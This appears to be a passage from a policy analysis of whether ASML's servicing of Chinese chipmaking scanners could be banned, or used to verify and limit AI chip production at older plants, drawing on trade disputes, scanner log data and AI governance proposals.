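| Without allied service, China's immersion fleet would decline | American Enterprise Institute | Cut-off plants still hold their usual overlay and output two years later |
| Countrywide limits would close gaps that company lists leave | House Select Committee on the CCP | Parts keep reaching restricted plants through other countries at the old rate |
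| Continued service speeds up Chinese scanners | Chiu | Chinese scanners improve just as fast in plants that ASML doesn't service |
| Others would take over the service at once | Fouquet | Cut-off scanners stand idle for months because nobody can diagnose or calibrate them |
| The MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development | Dassen | Chinese toolmakers keep to their earlier schedules, or fall behind them, after it becomes law |
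| American reach would damage cooperation between allies | Dutch government | The Netherlands adopts matching rules and enforces them fully |

### What a shortage of simple chips costs

Older chips are cheap, but carmakers cannot finish a car without them. In January 2023, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned that broad limits on DUV equipment could disrupt supplies for cars, computers, phones and energy infrastructure (Fortune, 2023). He had the same commercial interest as Fouquet. But the car industry had just been through a chip shortage, which the consultancy AlixPartners estimated had cut carmakers' 2021 production by 7.7 million vehicles and their revenue by $210 billion.

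The Nexperia case in autumn 2025 was a smaller and faster version of the same kind of dispute. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips in huge numbers. Its European plants produced the wafers, and a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, cut up and packaged most of them. On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over major decisions at the company, fearing that Wingtech would move Nexperia's technology and production to China. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting finished chips.

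Carmakers felt the effects within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico on 28 October and later put the cost of the shortage at about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion). European parts makers cut working hours. Reuters' *ASML CEO says Dutch-China tension has not hit chip-gear maker* (2025) reported that the standoff "snarled supply" of chips crucial to the global car market. China began to allow exports for civilian use in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

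The Nexperia dispute shows how little disruption to chip supply carmakers can absorb, but not how fast a servicing ban would reduce output, because nobody withheld a machine or a repair. If the machines decayed over several years, carmakers would have time to find other suppliers, which Nexperia's customers didn't have. They would need that time, because testing and approving a replacement chip may take a year or more.

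TrendForce forecast in 2023 that China would have about a third of the world's mature-node capacity by 2027. If a ban covered every Chinese mature line and cut output by 40%, as in the later years of the fleet model, the world would lose about 13% of its mature capacity, which is a rough upper limit. A ban on immersion service alone would remove much less. Chinese authorities could also reserve the remaining chips for domestic carmakers and appliance makers, which would push more of the shortage onto foreign buyers.

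In late October 2025 Nexperia's Dutch side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. By April 2026, according to Bits&Chips, the Chinese operation was switching to fully local chip production, so the cut-off led to a Chinese replacement in about five months. The case is a poor guide to substitution for immersion scanners, because the products were simple and Chinese plants could already make similar wafers. It is a better guide to substitution for parts and repairs for i-line machines, where local suppliers also exist.

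### Chinese retaliation

China has answered chip controls quickly before. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States extended its rules on chipmaking equipment, China banned exports to the United States of antimony and of gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optics. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and South Korea among the countries whose trade China has restricted for political ends, and concludes that these attempts sometimes worked.

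Rare earths give Beijing stronger leverage. These metals go into the magnets in electric motors, and China refines most of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. By May its magnet exports had fallen to about a quarter of their level a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that month, and Suzuki halted production of its Swift car in Japan.

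On 9 October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced much wider rules. Following the logic of the American foreign direct product rule, they would have required a licence even for some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Chips at 14 nanometres and finer, and the equipment to make them, would have faced case-by-case review. Scanner stages use motors with strong rare-earth magnets, so Beijing could have put pressure on ASML's production. Beijing suspended the October rules for a year after presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries. China's licensing system from April stayed in place.

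China might not respond to a servicing ban as it did in these episodes. It answered some earlier controls with little more than protests, and cutting off carmakers hurts its own exporters. But Beijing has good reason to think that retaliation works, because the United States and the Netherlands both faced pressure on their manufacturers in October 2025 and suspended the measures that had provoked it.

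Fouquet told Dutch television during the Nexperia dispute that it was important to talk before escalating. He has an interest in avoiding escalation, but the slow effect of a servicing ban supports his advice. The Dutch government suspended its Nexperia order after 50 days. In that time, a servicing ban would hardly have affected a well-stocked immersion line, and its effects on an i-line plant might take years to show. A government that imposed a ban would face retaliation long before it knew whether the ban was working.

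## Could service access reveal and limit what older plants make?

A servicing ban would end whatever view ASML now has of its Chinese customers' machines, which is the loss of control Fouquet warns about. A government could instead let the engineers keep working and ask them to share part of what they learn. How useful this would be depends on what a scanner's records contain. To monitor AI chip production at older plants, the government would need to know how many chips of each design a plant makes and who receives them, but the scanner only prints the patterns.

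### What a scanner records

Scanners log almost everything they do. *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis* (2022) describes a lithography machine that has thousands of types of log entry and can produce millions of entries in a fairly short working time. The paper uses the log to predict faults, for example in the robots that load and unload wafers. Anyone who can use such a log to detect a failing robot can probably also count the wafers it loaded. Liu's Leiden University master's thesis, *Pattern Mining Enabled Scanner Event-based Quantitative Analysis of Lithography Scanner Productivity Performance*, also uses event logs.

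The laser provides a separate record. Laser Focus World (2008) reported that chipmakers had enrolled more than 900 of Cymer's 3,300 installed light sources in a service programme with round-the-clock remote monitoring and running costs that rise with wafer output. A later tool in the same programme captures laser data in real time for each field on the wafer (EEJournal, 2015). Cymer has therefore long received something close to a production count for enrolled machines. The sources enrolled by 2008 are all old now, so at least some mature lines have worked under this arrangement.

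Scanners also handle mask identifiers. E109, a standard from the industry association SEMI, defines how a lithography machine exchanges them with the plant's central computer. PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard* explains that the standard lets a plant verify that the right mask is in place and track its use of each mask.

The plant therefore holds at least a copy of the mask records. It is less clear who owns the scanner's internal log, and no public contract between ASML and a Chinese plant seems to settle the question. If @lithos_graphein is right that plants cannot see some of the data, only ASML can read that part. But being able to read it wouldn't entitle ASML to share it. Customers treat production data as a trade secret, and China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without Beijing's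 approval.

Records from old machines may be patchy. HGP Auction published test results for a used ASML 1250B, a dry 193 nanometre scanner. The results include overlay measurements from 2005 to 2012, but for throughput there is only a note that there are no recent data. The machine's own log may have held more, but a buyer or inspector couldn't count on that.

A field engineer can report what the log doesn't record, such as how many scanners are on the plant floor and whether anyone has modified them. Some questions can't be answered from either source.

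| Question | Can the log or the engineer answer it? | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the scanner run? | Yes | |
| How many times did wafers pass through it? | Yes | |
| How many finished wafers did the plant make? | Only with logs from other scanners and a layer count for each product | The plant's routing records |
| Which masks did it use? | By identifier, not by pattern | The masks themselves |
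| How many chips work? | No | Test records |
| What does the chip do? | No | Design files, or a finished chip taken apart |
| Who receives it? | No | Packaging, shipping and customs records |

The plant's operator knows far more about a chip's purpose than the scanner's maker does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chip manufacturers can see much of the designs they produce, and that an independent laboratory can infer a chip's performance by taking it apart. Service access can show inspectors where to look, but they would still need the plant's records and some of its chips.

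### How much a plant could hide

Suppose one immersion scanner prints every layer of a 28 nanometre chip. It handles 275 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, and each wafer passes through it 40 times. In a year that makes

275 × 24 × 365 × 0.8 ≈ 1.93 million passes

1.93 million / 40 ≈ 48,000 finished wafers

This works out at 5,280 passes a day, which is realistic for a new machine. According to ASML product text reproduced by eTesters, the company's latest immersion models have exceeded 6,000 wafers a day.

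Suppose the plant secretly uses 5% of its wafers for an AI chip. That is about 2,400 wafers, or about 145,000 large chips at 60 per wafer, before the plant discards the defective ones.

An inspector who knew only the total number of passes could easily miss undeclared wafers. If the plant declares 40 passes per wafer for a process that needs 38, the same total covers about 50,700 wafers, 2,500 more than the plant declares. Plants also run test wafers, and they strip and reprint wafers whose pattern came out badly, so even an honest plant's log would not match its declared output exactly.

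The 145,000 hidden chips from a 28 nanometre line could matter even though each one is slow. Google's first tensor processing unit, an AI chip from 2015, was made on a 28 nanometre process and had roughly a twentieth of the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022. It could run trained AI systems but not train them. If a 28 nanometre training chip had a fiftieth of an H100's speed, the hidden chips would equal about 2,900 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100s. On paper, the hidden chips would have about 180 times that much computing power, but linking so many slow chips together would waste much of their speed.

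The same slowness makes the chips easier to find once they are running. Google's chip was rated at 75 watts, so 145,000 like it would draw about 11 megawatts, not counting cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. Satellites would therefore probably find the chips if they were all at one site, but might miss them if they were split among ten.

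### Counting masks and laser parts

Real plants spread the layers over many scanners of different kinds, and ASML's logs would miss any layer that a Nikon or Canon machine printed. An inspector would need records like those used in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), which reconstructed the routes wafers take through a plant by combining four of the plant's own data sources, including its routing information and a snapshot of work in progress.

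Mask identifiers solve part of this problem. Apart from reprints, every wafer passes under the mask for a given layer once, whichever scanner prints it. If the logs record 48,000 passes under the mask for the transistor gates, the plant made about 48,000 wafers of that product, no matter how many other layers it has.

A secret chip would also need its own set of masks. In the example, the logs would contain about 96,000 passes under identifiers the plant never declared. To hide them, the plant would have to falsify the logs or give the secret masks the identifiers of declared ones. Inspectors could test for relabelling by taking masks from the store at random and comparing their patterns with the declared products. Plants would resist this, because the patterns are their customers' designs. Counting masks would not reveal that a plant was making a declared chip and sending some of the output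 to an undeclared buyer.

A supplier can also check output more roughly from laser parts, without using the log. A busy scanner fires about 48 billion pulses a year, or some 25,000 for each pass in the example. A chamber rated for 60 billion pulses should therefore last about 2.4 million passes, or 60,000 wafers. A supplier that delivers chambers one at a time can estimate a line's output from its orders, and could limit that output by rationing chambers.

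The limit would be loose, because the number of pulses per pass depends on the resist and the laser, and laser chambers often outlast their ratings. It might expose a plant that had doubled its production, but not one that had diverted 5% of it. It wouldn't work at all on i-line machines, which use lamps instead of lasers.

### Service in exchange for access

Under conditional service, a plant would get parts and visits only if it gave access to this information. It would declare its scanners' serial numbers, its products, the passes each product needs and its mask identifiers. An inspector would join the engineers on their first visit to check the list and set up a tamper-resistant copy of the log. Every quarter the plant would release a summary showing passes per mask and laser pulses, but not exposure settings. Inspectors would compare the summary with the plant's purchases of blank wafers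 and take apart a few finished chips. If the figures agreed, the plant would receive the next quarter's parts.

A plant would have to hand back a worn part to get each new one. Otherwise, it could stockpile parts and then leave the scheme.

Makers already attach conditions to service for commercial reasons. Cymer, for example, offered one package of laser upgrades only to customers enrolled in its service programme. But a plant could refuse those upgrades and keep operating as before, whereas conditional service would apply to parts it needs to operate.

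Governments have also made supply depend on inspection. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government blocked checks on how a company used American goods, the department could put the company on a list of unverified buyers after 60 days and on the Entity List after another 60. China then allowed more checks, and that December the department removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the unverified list. So Beijing accepts some inspection when companies stand to lose supplies. But those visits are mainly to confirm that an item is where it should be, and asking for a record of everything a plant makes would be a much larger demand.

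The scheme could start with export licences. Dutch licences for spare parts already come up for renewal every year, and the June version of the MATCH Act would require licences for servicing. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States would have to set the same terms, or plants that disliked ASML's conditions could turn to Japanese suppliers. Chinese plants would reasonably see such a scheme as inspection by rival governments.

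An international body might be more acceptable. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues creates a technical body with a division for chip tracking and manufacturing safeguards, under a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. American plants would face inspection too. However, either country could veto the technical body's decisions, so it could hardly withdraw service from a Chinese plant over China's objection. The draft relies on each country to verify and enforce compliance in parallel, so the decision would return to national export authorities.

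### What happens when a plant cheats

Reprints or a faulty sensor could explain a mismatch of a few per cent, so it would justify questions and perhaps a visit at short notice. Undeclared masks would be more serious, and the inspecting body could respond by withholding upgrades, slowing deliveries of parts and finally ending service.

That last penalty works slowly, because in the fleet model described earlier, spare parts keep every scanner running for two years after a cut-off. A plant with that stock could stop cooperating and switch its whole output to AI chips. In two years one scanner would print about 96,000 wafers, or 5.8 million chips, forty times as many as it would by secretly diverting 5% of its output for a year. Limiting the plant's stock of spare parts therefore matters more than making the log accurate to the last per cent.

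Existing stocks are a problem from the start, because exchanging worn parts one for one doesn't reduce the spares that plants already hold. The threat to withdraw service also weakens with every year of independent repair experience and every Chinese laser that works. A government would get its best terms early, while plants still feared losing service, and much worse terms after a ban, when the surviving plants had learned to manage without the maker.

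Conditional service would be easiest to enforce at 45 to 28 nanometres, where plants depend most on the machine maker. An i-line plant could refuse the conditions and do without the maker's service almost at once. Fortunately, the 45 to 28 nanometre plants also make the mature chips that are most useful for AI.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a site under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to divert material but never did. Diversions that nobody noticed would be missing from this record, but it suggests that regular inspection deters cheating at declared sites.

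Service access can't be relied on to find secret plants, since engineers visit only the plants that call them. Nuclear inspections have the same limitation. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War.

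Chips are also harder to account for than uranium. Inspectors can weigh and sample nuclear material, and a missing kilogram is suspicious whatever its intended use. Weighing wafers would not show whether they hold AI chips or car chips, because both weigh the same. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh the vehicles that left, without going inside. This worked because missiles are large, whereas a few boxes of chips would fit in a car.

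Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, so covering a few hundred chip plants would not be unprecedented. Getting competing companies to open their production records would be harder than covering that many plants.

### What AI governance proposals say about chip plants

Researchers have proposed monitoring chip plants since at least 2023, mostly as part of international agreements to limit the training of powerful AI systems. Their proposals focus on advanced plants because there are so few. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen facilities able to make chips at 14 nanometres or finer. He proposed monitoring their production lines, for example with continuous video of key machines, and recording each chip's owner from production onward. Countries could detect each other's new plants by tracking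 the supply of lithography equipment.

He comes closest to discussing service in that last step. Lithography makers know where new machines go and can track them for decades by servicing them.

Several proposals would use chipmaking machines to check a plant's declarations. Baker suggested putting instruments on the machines or their power supply to reveal unreported production, and also checking material purchases and shipments through the plant's gates. Sastry and colleagues (2024) repeat the idea of built-in instruments in a footnote to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* about "ghost chips", which a plant makes but never registers. A scanner's log already contains some of the information these instruments would collect.

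Counting machines is a cruder method. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests estimating a plant's maximum output from its number of lithography machines or its floor area. In the example above, a scanner running without a break could print 60,000 wafers a year, 12,000 more than it does at 80% uptime. With only a machine count to check against, the plant could therefore hide five times as much production. The paper also proposes that inspectors examine sample chips partway through production, which would reveal much more about a chip's purpose than any log.

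The later papers add rules for inspectors to enforce. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists production caps, a requirement to make only authorised designs, and shutdowns that satellites and electricity data can confirm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have plants report volumes and sales to a global registry, and inspectors would check those reports against output logs and customs papers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors also use cameras and employee interviews to confirm that a plant has no more capacity than it claims. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates plant monitoring and equipment restrictions as possible now and full production controls as possible soon, but its main example of restricted equipment is EUV, which mature plants don't use.

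None of these proposals uses servicing for verification. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that six track chip production, three include plant inspections and two control exports of chipmaking equipment. Their comparison has no category for servicing. The draft treaty's article on chip production controls the sale and transfer of equipment, which might cover spare parts, but it doesn't mention repairs, software updates or engineers.

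Mature nodes get little attention either. The draft treaty comes closest to covering them, because it would monitor any plant "potentially producing AI chips" and halt AI chip production wherever monitoring isn't feasible. A 28 nanometre plant might qualify, but the draft leaves the definitions to an unwritten annex. Under the draft, inspectors would recognise current AI chips partly by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type. Google's 2015 chip used ordinary memory, so it would not have met that criterion.

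Sastry and colleagues argue for leaving most chips out because far more companies make ordinary chips, and controls on all of them would burden privacy and economic growth and concentrate too much power. The argument is strong against a registry of every chip but weaker against counting masks at mature plants equipped to make large logic chips, because that count wouldn't follow the chips to their buyers.

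The case for ignoring older plants also weakens with time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, in less than four years a chip with a fiftieth of an H100's speed could do what requires an H100 today. Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on plants to weaken as these requirements fall, because simpler plants will be able to make good enough chips. But they expect hidden data centres to become impossible to find even sooner, because data centres are smaller than plants. If so, plants may be the last place where inspectors can count chips.

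### Plants that refuse and makers that won't inspect

Shavit stresses that his system needs the continuous consent of those it monitors. Conditional service would pressure plants to consent, but they could still refuse. The plants most likely to make AI chips in secret have the most reason to refuse, and they may have enough state support to do without ASML. A plant linked to Huawei would be very unlikely to give a foreign government a quarterly list of its masks. The plants that joined would mostly be commercial makers of car and power chips, which have little to hide.

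Their participation would still help, because investigators could concentrate on the plants that refused. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to handle a small number of states that refuse to have their AI chips tracked, as long as they don't hold too many. Similarly, if three of fifty plants refused, intelligence agencies could watch those three. But if Beijing told all fifty to refuse, there would be no scheme, and the governments that proposed it would have to choose between a ban and ordinary service.

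ASML shows no wish to become an inspector. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), it rejected any suggestion that it had offered to act on behalf of any government. It has good commercial reasons to avoid the role. A plant that believed its service engineer reported to the Dutch or US government would keep the engineer away from everything except the broken part, and customers outside China would wonder who was reading their logs.

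Governments might not trust the maker's reports anyway. According to TechSpot, ASML's assurances about its EUV fleet did not persuade several senior American officials, who believed the company was not acting in good faith. They also said ASML had given technological support to SwaySure, a restricted Chinese chip company. They treated ASML's presence in Chinese plants as a gap in the controls rather than a source of information. Old dry scanners, which traders can resell without telling ASML, are also much harder to track than EUV machines.

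Separating repair from checking would make the makers' role easier to accept. ASML, Nikon and Canon would supply a standard summary from each machine, which the plant could read before the summary left the building. Inspectors from another body would do the checking and decide whether the next parts could ship. The makers' engineers would only repair scanners, though a plant would still have to trust that they did nothing else.
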